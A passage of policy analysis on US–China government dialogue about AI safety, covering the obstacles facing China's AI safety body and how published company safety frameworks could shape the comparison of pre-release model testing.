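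CnAISDA also faced obstacles to working with the United States. In mid-2025 Singer and colleagues doubted whether it could engage easily, given the uncertain future of its American counterpart, the Trump administration's emphasis on opportunity over safety, and hawkish attitudes in both countries. The two governments avoided these obstacles in their 2026 dialogue by starting with He Lifeng and Bessent, who already met about trade. But this meant that safety specialists were not in charge of the talks, and neither man runs an institute that can test a model.

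The companies' best chance to influence the dialogue may come when officials turn from procedure to content. If Washington and Beijing compare how they test models before release, as Bessent expects, they will need methods to compare. The published frameworks of Western signatories, the Shanghai text and the framework Zhipu wrote with Concordia AI would be obvious starting points. Yuyuan Tantian's report suggests that people outside government already have some access to the process. It drew on conversations with a former OpenAI engineer, participants in unofficial US–China meetings and the California state senator Jerry McNerney, who proposed that California move first while federal cooperation was slow.
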